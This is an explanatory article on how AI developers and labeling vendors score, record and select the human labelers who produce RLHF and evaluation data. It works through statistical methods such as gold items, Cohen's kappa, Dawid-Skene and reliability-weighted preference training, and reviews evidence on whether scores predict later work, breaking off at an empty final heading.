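# Keeping performance records on the people who label AI training data

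## What the records contain and who keeps them

AI developers pay large numbers of people to write, rank, grade and tag the examples used to train and test their models. These people are called annotators, raters, taskers, contributors or tutors; "labeler" here covers them all. Some work directly for a developer. Many more are contractors who move between projects as work comes and goes. They work for vendors, companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor that recruit and manage labelers for developers. Whoever runs a project learns something about how well each labeler did. If that information is kept after the project ends and remains linked to the labeler, it becomes a track record that someone can use to decide who gets the next job.

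Track records matter for alignment, the effort to make AI models behave as people intend, because several of its usual methods depend on labelers' judgments.

### The work

The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeler reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, and marks which answer is better. Labelers at Surge AI also explained their choices, according to *Surge AI*, Contrary Research's company profile for investors. The developer typically uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. Many comparisons have no agreed correct answer, so nobody can simply mark the labeler right or wrong. Yet a labeler who regularly picks the longer or more flattering reply nudges the model toward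 giving such replies.

On other projects, labelers grade answers one at a time against written criteria, or write the criteria themselves. Edwin Chen, Surge AI's chief executive, described how this can go wrong in *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast. If the task is an eight-line poem about the moon, a shallow grader passes any poem that has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Chen wants graders who can tell whether the poem is any good. A short entrance test is unlikely to identify them, so a vendor has a reason to keep track of them once it finds them.

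Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. According to Sacra's *Surge Turns Vendors Into Safety Stack*, also investor research, red-teamers write unusual prompts, jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get a model past its safety training) and stress tests in specialist fields, and Anthropic uses the results in its decisions about safeguards and releases. Red-teamers are hard to score because someone who finds no failures may have made little effort, or the model may have few failures to find.

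Labelers also do simpler tasks. Outlier is Scale AI's labeling platform, and its *Frequently asked questions* lists tasks such as writing prompts and ranking or improving a model's responses.

### Monitoring a project and remembering a person

Project managers typically check labelers using gold items, agreement scores and approval ratings. A gold item is a task whose accepted answer the managers already know. They mix these items in at random without telling the labelers, and may remove people who repeatedly get them wrong, a practice that Masakhane's *Annotation quality control* describes as common. An agreement score is how often a labeler gives the same answer as other labelers, or as the majority. In *The pitfalls of inter-rater reliability in data labeling and machine learning*, Surge AI advises against equating agreement with quality, because low agreement may reflect real ambiguity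 in the language. An approval rating is the share of a labeler's past submissions that clients accepted.

A project can use gold items and agreement scores to monitor labelers without creating a lasting record of their performance. According to its *Quality control* page, Potato, a software tool for running labeling projects, writes each labeler's results on gold items and attention checks to a file in the project's output folder. It reads the file back whenever it restarts, so a crash does not erase anyone's failures or readmit someone it has blocked. Managers can see each labeler's pass rate and individual failures. But the file belongs to the project, so the next project starts with no history of any labeler unless somebody copies the results elsewhere.

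An approval rating is a lasting record, since it requires somebody to keep count across many jobs. Much other vendor practice is hard for outsiders to classify, because a vendor may disclose that it scores every labeler without saying whether it keeps the scores after the project ends.

### What goes into a record

Chen told Lenny's Podcast that Surge AI gathers "thousands of signals" on its workers, including their keystrokes, how fast they answer and reviewers' assessments of their work. Surge also trains models on labelers' output and checks whether those models improve. Of the measures vendors describe, this is the closest to what the customer is paying for, though it must be hard to separate one person's effect on a model from everyone else's.

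Records can also cover a labeler's reliability. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), for two decades the best-known marketplace for small online tasks, recorded how often a worker accepted a task and then let it expire, according to TurkerView, a forum for MTurk workers. For projects that pay by the hour, Mercor recommends monitoring each labeler's time efficiency and notes that companies often use tracking tools such as Hubstaff. Records may also include reviewers' comments. On Outlier, labelers review one another's work, and in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025), Scale AI described a pilot feature that let people ask for more context on feedback they had received.

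The records also contain facts about the person. Mercor considers interviews, work experience, education, GitHub profiles and Google Scholar citations when it picks people for a project. Prolific, a marketplace that supplies people for academic studies and AI tasks, flags participants whom clients have reported for using AI to write their answers, according to its *Methodological Justification Pack*. Prolific also matches a live video selfie to a government document before anyone can start, and repeats the selfie later at unannounced times. The rest of the record depends on this identity data, because someone who can open a second account can evade a ban.

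Whoever keeps the records need not show clients everything in them. According to Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers*, clients see limited demographic and performance information under a participant's ID, but not the participant's name or address.

### Four kinds of keeper

**Marketplaces.** The best documented case is MTurk, which Amazon launched in late 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Clients posted tasks, and workers who met a task's conditions could take it. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a reference page for programmers, describes the records used in those conditions. The system tracked the percentage of each worker's submissions that were approved and the number of tasks approved, updating both as the person worked. A client could require a minimum for either and could also hide a task from workers who fell short.

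Amazon considered the percentage statistically meaningless for small numbers, so it showed 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions. A newcomer with 99 submissions, half of them rejected, therefore looked better than a veteran at 98%. Amazon's remedy was for clients to also require more than 100 approved tasks, which excluded good newcomers as well as bad ones.

In addition to the ordinary record, Amazon awarded a "Masters" qualification to workers with superior performance over thousands of tasks. It chose them using statistical models of client and marketplace data, according to an Amazon statement quoted in CloudResearch's *Selecting worker requirements*. Clients could also keep private records. Amazon's guidance explained that a client could give its own workers a score and require a minimum score for later tasks. A labeler could thus have an excellent rating across the marketplace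 and a poor one with a particular client.

MTurk's closure shows a weakness in any record held by a single company. In its *Closure FAQs* (2026), Amazon tells workers how to collect their pay and tax documents and says their transaction history will be available until January 28, 2027, but it does not mention approval ratings or any way to take them elsewhere. Kauffman, a former full-time worker on the site, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that some people had spent decades building a livelihood there and got about a month's notice.

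Prolific updates participants' quality scores as clients approve, reject or report their work. It removes people who accumulate too many rejections and does not let banned participants back. It invites 13% of waitlist applicants, and 55% of those pass onboarding, so about 7% of applicants get in. Clients with AI tasks can pick people from their own earlier studies, according to Prolific's *AI Task Builder FAQs*. Sacra's investor research report, *Vetted Participants Drive AI Safety*, reports that the company has years of performance history on its active participants.

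**Vendors.** The large vendors publish less, and what they publish is partly advertising. Mercor is the most explicit. It defines measures of quality, volume and cost for each labeler, and often writes a new quality rubric for each project. It uses these measures to remove weak performers and bring in replacements "within hours to days". This does not establish whether Mercor carries a labeler's figures over to the next client. Its list of what it considers when selecting people is mostly credentials and does not mention performance on earlier Mercor projects, though the list ends with "and more".

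Surge AI's practice looks more like a lasting record. Chen, its chief executive, said in an interview that the company knows who is good at poetry and who is better at essays or technical documentation, and uses those signals to decide who suits a project. His account is good evidence that Surge selects on past performance, but weak evidence of how well the selection works. Surge AI's FAQ mentions gold standards, outlier detection, entry exams and custom teams. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* makes the more specific claim that Surge monitors "worker trust scores" in real time, but this is reported rather than documented.

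Scale AI's *Our commitment to contributors* describes the Oracle Program, which rewards people on Outlier who "consistently deliver high-quality, reliable work" with priority projects and enhanced support. "Consistently" implies that someone reviews each person's work across more than one task, but Scale does not state the threshold for entry. Outlier has also said that it was testing Expert Match, a feature that would let customers search for, screen and invite labelers themselves. DataAnnotation, another labeling platform, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it adds workers to projects based on expertise and performance.

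**Third parties.** CloudResearch, a company through which social scientists ran studies on MTurk, built a record from many clients' experience with workers. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several CloudResearch staff, explains the method. A researcher who got poor data from a worker could put that worker on an exclusion list, which blocked the worker from the researcher's future studies without rejecting the work already done. CloudResearch then looked for workers whom several researchers had flagged. It added its own test surveys and technical checks, such as whether someone was answering a US-only study from abroad or using the same device to take a survey twice. By 2022 it had placed roughly 100,000 workers in an Approved group and about 65,000 in a Blocked group. The paper also tests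 whether the two groups differ in later work.

Excluding a worker involved no rejection, so it did not change their approval rating on MTurk. A worker could keep a perfect public rating and still be kept out of studies because of a second record held by another company. CloudResearch now shows people a version of this judgment on Connect, its own marketplace. According to its *Participant Quality Score* page, an account is either in "Good Standing" or "Restricted", and restricted participants should expect few projects or none.

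These were mainly survey participants, and the method does not transfer easily to RLHF. CloudResearch's clients all recruited from one marketplace, so complaints from different researchers could be matched to the same account. Competing AI vendors may each have a separate account for the same person, and they have little commercial reason to tell one another who their best workers are.

**Developers.** A developer can also employ labelers itself and keep whatever records it likes. Elon Musk's company xAI employed a large team of them to train its chatbot Grok. It added about 700 people to the team between February and September 2025 and advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour for "AI tutors", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. That September it laid off at least 500 of the team, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of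 data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). These reports don't show what xAI recorded about each tutor, and developers' own records remain the least documented of all.

### How many people this concerns

The largest recent figure comes from *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, which the privacy group noyb published on October 27, 2026, as it filed complaints over Outlier's monitoring and biometric checks. The sources count different things, so their figures can't be compared without checking the units.

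| Pool | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | more than 900,000 freelance workers | October 2026 | noyb |
| Outlier | "hundreds of thousands" connected with work since 2023 | April 2025 | Scale AI |
| Mercor | more than 300,000 experts in its talent pool | undated | Mercor |
| Prolific | about 200,000 active participants | undated | Sacra |
| Surge AI | about 50,000 expert contractors | undated, given with 2024 revenue | Sacra |
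| MTurk | more than 500,000 once signed up | before its closure in September 2026 | Kauffman |

Adding these figures together would overstate the number of people working, because one person may hold accounts with several companies and the pools include people who rarely or never get work. Outlier said, some time before the April 2025 figure, that "tens of thousands" of contributors had earned money there in the previous year. A cautious reading is that the main vendors have well over a million accounts between them, held by a smaller, unknown number of people, and that a fraction of those people work in any given week.

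With pools of that size, no manager can know the labelers personally, so managers need a rule for deciding who sees a task. A vendor or developer could keep full records on each person and use them to select labelers. It could keep limited records, such as a list of exams passed and proven fraud, and delete the scores when a project ends. Or it could keep no performance records and test everyone again for each project. The tools for this already exist, since entry exams and gold items work just as well on strangers. But labelers would have to prove themselves every time, and the developer would pay again for information that someone may already have had.

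## Scoring a labeler within one project

A vendor can score a labeler within a project by comparing the labeler's answers with known answers, other labelers' answers, or a statistical estimate of the right answers. The score's reliability depends heavily on how many answers went into it.

### Accuracy on gold items

A labeler's accuracy on gold items is the number right divided by the number answered. This is easy to compute and to explain to the labeler, but luck greatly affects the score on a short test. Suppose a project admits anyone who gets at least 9 of 10 gold items right, hoping to let in people who are right 90% of the time and keep out people who are right 80% of the time. About 38% of the 80% labelers will pass, and about 26% of the 90% labelers will fail.

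Suppose instead that the project will accept only a 5% chance of passing an 80% labeler, and wants an 80% chance of passing a 90% labeler. The usual formula for the number of items is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.842\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 83$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The pass mark is 73 right out of 83. If one task in ten is a gold item, a labeler will have done about 830 tasks by the end of this test. Telling a 90% labeler from an 85% one takes about 283 gold items.

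Even a hundred items leave a labeler's accuracy quite uncertain. Someone who gets 80 of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give this example, with a slightly narrower interval, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. They complain that people rarely publish such intervals for agreement scores, which are even less certain.

I think the best statistical argument for track records is that they combine evidence across projects. A single project with ten gold items provides very little evidence about a labeler, but ten such projects provide a hundred items. The total is meaningful only if the projects test the same ability.

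A cheaper remedy is to distrust short tests. Shrinkage pulls each labeler's score toward the pool average, strongly when there are few answers and weakly when there are many. Suppose the pool average is 85% and the manager gives it the weight of 20 items. Every labeler then starts with 17 imaginary right answers out of 20:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{17 + \text{number right}}{20 + \text{number answered}}$$

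A newcomer with 10 right of 10 gets 27/30, or 90.0%, and a veteran with 180 right of 200 gets 197/220, or 89.5%. The ten-point gap in raw accuracy shrinks to half a point, but the veteran's estimate is more certain. If the manager's starting belief is a beta distribution, the usual choice, the chance that true accuracy exceeds 85% is about 83% for the newcomer and 98% for the veteran. A manager who mainly wants to avoid weak labelers should therefore prefer the veteran, despite the slightly lower estimate. Amazon did the opposite of shrinkage when it automatically gave MTurk newcomers a 100% rating.

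Gold items also need an accepted answer, which many preference comparisons lack. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that people's preferences differ, so an unusual choice doesn't show that the labeler was careless. It proposes using a reward model to select comparisons that can serve as gold items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests giving labelers a random subset of their comparisons a second time and checking whether they repeat their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a reliability score that combines several such checks, including whether a labeler's answers stay the same over time and when the question is framed differently. Consistency checks should catch random clicking, but they won't catch a labeler who consistently picks the longer reply.

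### Agreement with other labelers

When nobody knows the right answers, a labeler can be scored on agreement with the majority's answer instead. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, call majority voting the simplest and most naive way to combine answers, though a widely used one. It can fail when only a few very accurate people give the correct answer, and an agreement score then penalizes those people.

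Shared mistakes also count as agreement. Suppose two labelers are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Some agreement is pure chance, and Cohen's kappa tries to remove it:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two labelers' rates of using each label and adding up the results gives $A_e$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

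Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, as "harmful" often is in safety work. Suppose two labelers each mark 95% of replies harmless and agree on 90% of all replies. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. If each had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A kappa score is therefore hard to interpret later unless the record also shows how often each labeler used each label.

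Kappa also cannot show which of two labelers is at fault. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two people who always chose the wrong answer on a task with two possible answers would agree perfectly.

### The Dawid-Skene method

The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working on errors in patient records. They wanted each observer's error rates even though nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method estimates the true answers and the error rates together. In labeling terms, it works as follows:

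1. Guess the true answer to each item, usually from the share of labelers who gave each answer.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each labeler gives each answer for each true answer. The result is the labeler's confusion matrix. Also calculate how common each true answer is.
3. Use the matrices to update the guesses. For each possible true answer, multiply how common it is by each labeler's probability of responding as they did. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
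4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each mark four chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The last two columns show the estimated probability that each reply is unsafe, before and after one round.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cal | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 0.67 | 0.83 |
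| 3 | safe | safe | safe | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | safe | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The starting guesses add up to two unsafe replies and two safe ones. Ana marked replies 1 and 2 unsafe, and these account for 1.67 of the two unsafe replies, so Ana's estimated rate of catching unsafe replies is 1.67/2, or 83%. The same arithmetic gives the rest of step 2:

| Labeler | Unsafe replies marked unsafe | Safe replies marked safe |
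|---|---|---|
| Ana | 83% | 83% |
| Ben | 100% | 50% |
| Cal | 50% | 100% |

Step 3 then revises the estimate for reply 2, which Ana and Ben called unsafe and Cal called safe. The figure for "unsafe" is 0.5 × 0.83 × 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.208. The figure for "safe" is 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.042. Rescaling gives a probability of 0.83 that the reply is unsafe. Cal's dissent counts for less than it did in the simple vote, because Cal seems to miss half the unsafe replies.

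Ben and Cal both average 75%, but Ben raises false alarms and Cal misses problems. A record with a single accuracy figure would not show this difference. Ben would suit a project that needs to catch every dangerous reply, while Cal would suit one that must avoid false alarms.

The example also shows how the method goes wrong on little data. Each further round halves Ana's estimated error rate, so the estimate approaches zero even though it is based on only four replies and no known answers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes overfitting as a drawback of Dawid-Skene and offers variants meant to reduce it. The risk grows with the number of possible answers, because each labeler's matrix then has more rates to estimate. On a five-point scale, it has 20 separate rates. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction to each count, which keeps every estimated rate above zero.

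With enough data, the method can justifiably overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two mediocre labelers choose category 1 and a better one chooses category 2. Because the mediocre labelers often mistake category 2 for category 1, the probability that they are right is only 11%. The two researchers also applied the model to a real task, identifying which sense of a word a sentence used, with up to 25 labels per item. Most items got a high-confidence answer, even for words on which trained labelers had agreed poorly, though high confidence under a model doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. The labels cost less than half as much as those from the conventional approach.

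The main assumption is that, given the true answer, labelers err independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification that has nonetheless been very useful. If several labelers share a misconception, or paste in answers from the same chatbot, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right and raises their scores. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) addresses this problem for AI judges by directly modeling the links between their errors.

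The basic method also has no term for how hard an item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that adds one. GLAD bases the chance of a right answer on the labeler's ability multiplied by the item's easiness, so a mistake on a hard item lowers the labeler's score less than a mistake on an easy one.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simple majority voting beat two more complex methods, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, when 10 to 20 fairly good labelers had answered. Dawid-Skene is most useful when labelers make different kinds of mistakes and each has labeled enough items to reveal them.

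### Excluding labelers or weighting them

A manager can use the scores to exclude weak labelers or to give their answers less weight. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that taking logarithms of the Dawid-Skene probabilities turns them into a weighted vote. When there are two equally common answers and each labeler is equally accurate on both, a labeler who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds.

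A labeler who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets zero. One 90% labeler therefore outvotes two 70% labelers, whose combined weight is 1.69, but loses to three, whose combined weight is 2.54. The 90% labeler has a 62% chance of being right when two 70% labelers disagree, and the three have a 59% chance of being right when they disagree with the 90% labeler.

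These weights make shrinkage essential. A labeler who gets 10 out of 10 right has a raw accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, which would outvote the whole pool. Shrinking the accuracy estimate to 90% reduces the weight to 2.20.

Weighting labelers' votes uses what a mediocre labeler knows and avoids treating people just above and just below a cut-off very differently. But the project pays full price for labels that will count for little. Weighting also requires several labels per item, since a lone label wins whatever its weight. Excluding a labeler saves that money but risks losing a good one who scored badly on a test by chance.

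*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) tests exclusion on preference labels. Its method is meant for ordinary chatbot users, whom a developer can't easily test with gold items. It shows users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, on the theory that attentive users will choose the stronger model's reply more often. Cai and Li simulated users, typically 400 with 50 comparisons each, and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one simulated pool, a model trained on everyone's labels beat the starting model 63% of the time, and a model trained on the filtered labels beat it 67% of the time. In another pool, filtering raised the figure from 58% to 64%.

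Keeping 80% worked best when most users were attentive, while a stricter cut-off worked better for pools with more careless users. When both replies came from the same model, the filter had no useful signal and didn't improve the win rate. The simulation's careless users chose at random, but real careless labelers may share habits, such as a taste for confident-sounding replies, which would make them harder to detect.

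### Reliability scores in preference training

Much preference training doesn't use scores like these. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a research dataset with four labels per comparison, and picks one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to training a separate reward model, adjusts the model directly to favor the replies that labelers chose. Its standard form treats every label as equally trustworthy.

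*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) combines DPO with Dawid-Skene. Its method, RGPO, first estimates a confusion matrix for each labeler over three answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. The labeler's reliability score is the average rate of correct answers in the matrix. RGPO then infers the true preference for each comparison and drops the inferred ties.

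Next, it weights each remaining comparison by how strongly the reliable labelers agree. A unanimous vote scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable labelers scores only 0.03. A rescaling step then narrows these differences. Its formula keeps every weight at or above one half, so even a badly contested comparison has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

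The researchers trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using DPO and two related methods. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 labelers, RGPO improved all six combinations of model and method on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. Win rates adjusted for reply length rose by 0.9 to 7.0 percentage points. For Llama with DPO, the rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, four combinations improved and two got slightly worse.

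Most of the benefit seems to come from the reliability estimates. Without them, the Llama win rate fell back to 35.8%, whereas removing only the agreement weights left it at 37.5%. But the estimates also changed which comparisons the model trained on. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an equal vote, and so discarded many more contested cases. When the researchers instead simply removed the comparisons labelers felt least confident about, the win rate rose to 36.1%, and the gain on Arena-Hard was about half of RGPO's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping doubtful comparisons, which doesn't require knowing who is a good labeler.

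The results on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, strengthen that suspicion. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's index number as if it identified a person. Llama's adjusted win rate with DPO still rose by three points, about as much as on MultiPref. The researchers argue that the scores given to replies differ systematically by index number. But a gain without real identities is weak support for keeping records on individuals.

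The scores would need careful handling in a track record. The lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few comparisons, so copying them into a permanent file would penalize newcomers. The researchers also say that someone who labeled many ambiguous comparisons won't be unfairly penalized. That claim seems too strong, because their confusion matrices, like those of Dawid and Skene, don't account for an item's difficulty.

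RGPO assumes that every comparison has one true answer that nobody can observe. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device for combining conflicting labels and say it isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But a labeler who consistently holds a minority view still looks unreliable in the calculation, so their judgments may be less likely to survive selection.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption but needs only one label per comparison, because it checks each label against the model being trained. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the labeler's preferred reply is better. RE-PO then puts the probability that the label is correct at 79% if the labeler's current reliability is 90%, and at 39% if it is 60%. The labeler's new reliability is the average of these probabilities over all their labels. Training alternates between updating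 the model and updating the labelers' reliabilities.

On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. But it also helped on data without labeler identities, where the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one person. Mistral's win rate with DPO rose by seven points on that data.

RE-PO is circular in a way that matters for alignment, because it judges labelers partly by whether the model agrees with them. A labeler who spots a fault that the model can't yet recognize may lose credit for it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which began with models that already behaved reasonably well.

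*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026) describes a method that uses no labeler scores. It weights each comparison individually, and lowers the weight when the model strongly disagrees with the label. The researchers trained a small model with this method and with ordinary DPO on 19,852 comparisons, after deliberately reversing some of the labels. They then measured each method's win rate against a model trained by DPO on the unaltered labels. As the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 35%, while the new method's stayed between 53% and 55%.

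It achieved this even though it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Luo and colleagues prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. If a careful labeler would choose the better reply only 90% of the time, and reversed and correct labels are equally common, any method that judges from one label whether it was reversed will be wrong at least 10% of the time. A score for the labeler could help, since it combines weak evidence from many comparisons. This experiment couldn't test that, because the researchers reversed labels at random, regardless of who had made them.

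These methods also differ in what they mean by reliability. RE-PO gives a labeler the same error rate on easy and hard comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, describe a common alternative in which errors cluster on close calls. The probability that a labeler prefers the better reply is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in quality between the replies and $\beta$ is the labeler's reliability. With a difference of 1, a labeler with $\beta = 2$ picks the better reply 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. With a difference of 4, the figures are nearly 100% and 88%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates reliability and reply quality together, by updating each in turn.

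Liu and colleagues consider a single fixed $\beta$ per person restrictive, because the same labeler may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt, so each labeler needs several scores, each based on fewer answers.

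## Whether a score predicts work on the next project

If a labeler can be reliable on some types of prompt and unreliable on others, a score from one project may be a poor predictor of their work on the next. Carry-over is how well the score predicts that work, and a track record with no carry-over doesn't help in choosing people.

### What carry-over is worth

Carry-over can be expressed as a correlation, $r$. It is 0 if past scores don't predict later accuracy at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. If accuracy in the pool follows a bell curve, choosing the people with the best scores raises average accuracy by

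$$\text{gain} = i \times r \times \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy in the pool, a measure of how much labelers differ, and $i$ depends on how choosy the manager is. It is about 1.4 for a manager who takes the top 20% and 0.8 for one who takes the top half.

A plausible value for $\sigma$ is 6 percentage points, roughly the spread that Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* among MTurk workers who wrote questions and answers about images. Taking the top 20% then gains 1.4 × $r$ × 6 points, which is 5.0 points if $r$ is 0.6 and 1.7 points if $r$ is 0.2. In a pool that averages 88%, the larger gain would cut the error rate from 12% to 7%, and the smaller to just over 10%. A vendor that needs half its pool gains only 2.9 points even when $r$ is 0.6.

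These workers all had approval ratings of at least 95%, and the spread comes from those who had done at least 100 tasks. An unscreened pool probably varies more, which would make selection more valuable.

### The same task over several months

Hata and colleagues studied whether people who label images for months grow tired or careless. They analyzed about nine million pieces of work from three MTurk projects lasting three to nine months, and followed everyone who had done at least 100 tasks.

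| Work | Workers followed | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Voting on whether those answers were right | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Accuracy here means agreement with a majority of other workers, which is a weak standard for subtle judgments but a reasonable one for simple facts about pictures. The researchers checked 1,000 of the majority decisions by hand and agreed with 98.2% of them.

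They then tried to predict each worker's accuracy on the last tenth of their question-writing tasks. Guessing that everyone would match the pool average gave an average error of 6.9 points. Using each worker's accuracy on their first five tasks cut the error to 3.4 points. Each task called for 14 questions with answers, so the prediction used 70 of them, a small sample of months of work. Averaging a worker's first 200 tasks instead of the first five reduced the error only to 3.0 points, but a model that allowed for early learning reduced it to 1.4.

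This is good evidence that accuracy is stable, but it concerns the same people continuing the same task. It also covers only workers who stayed for at least 200 tasks. Among the workers with at least 100 tasks, only 25 appeared in all three projects, which is too few to tell much about whether accuracy carries over from one kind of work to another.

Hata and colleagues also tested one reason why scores might not carry over to the next project. If people do only as much as a project demands, someone who scores well because a project is strict will score worse on a lenient one. The researchers randomly assigned 1,134 workers to versions of a task that involved checking image descriptions. Some workers had to get 96% of their last 30 attention checks right to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. Within each group, only some workers could see their current rating and the cut-off.

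Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 93.3% to 95.2%, and neither the cut-off nor its visibility made a statistically significant difference. People facing the 70% cut-off didn't slack off. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% cut-off and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they fell below it. The strict cut-off changed who stayed in the pool without noticeably improving accuracy. If labelers do have a natural level they keep to, choosing accurate labelers matters more than using threats to improve the others.

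### From one client to another

MTurk's approval rating was an attempt to carry a worker's record from one project to the next by combining the decisions of every client the worker had ever had. It once worked fairly well. In an experiment published in 2014 with 694 workers, only 2.6% of those with ratings above 95% failed any of the attention checks they received, compared with 33.9% of those with lower ratings. The highly rated workers also answered personality questionnaires more consistently, and adding attention checks to the survey made no difference to the quality of their data.

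Less than a decade later, the rating was much less informative. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited MTurk workers to judge summaries of documents, admitting only those with at least 99% approval and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Of the first 200, 62 failed a check that told them to ignore the question and pick certain answers. One reason the rating didn't screen them out is that clients had almost stopped rejecting bad work. Researchers still use approval filters. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) recruited only workers with approval above 95%.

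CloudResearch used a fuller record than the approval rating to sort workers into its Approved and Blocked groups. Hauser and colleagues tested whether those groups predicted the quality of new work, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited about 300 people from each group and another 300 from MTurk at large who met the usual conditions of 95% approval and 100 approved tasks. Everyone took the same survey.

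| Measure | Approved | MTurk at large | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions right, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Gave an implausible price for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

Any price over $20 counted as implausible, and the highest was $780,000. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but its result agrees with those of the comparisons they had planned. On the reading questions, the gap between the Approved and Blocked groups was about one standard deviation (Cohen's $d$ of 1.01), which psychologists consider large. That gap corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.45 when group membership is treated as a yes-or-no score.

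The gap that matters to a client is between the Approved group and MTurk at large. It is smaller, because most people on MTurk aren't in the Blocked group, with $d$ at 0.43 for the reading questions and 0.53 for the attention checks. These differences are still useful, given that the record cost the client almost nothing to consult. Five of the six researchers worked for CloudResearch, which sells access to the Approved group, but the study was registered in advance, which limits how far that could have influenced the main results.

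The survey mostly tested whether people read the questions, understood ordinary English and answered honestly. CloudResearch's screening tests checked much the same things, so the experiment partly shows that people who fail one attention test tend to fail another. It seems safe to conclude that carelessness and fraud carry over between clients. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether skill carries over, which is what people running an alignment project need to know once they have excluded careless workers.

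### From one kind of work to another

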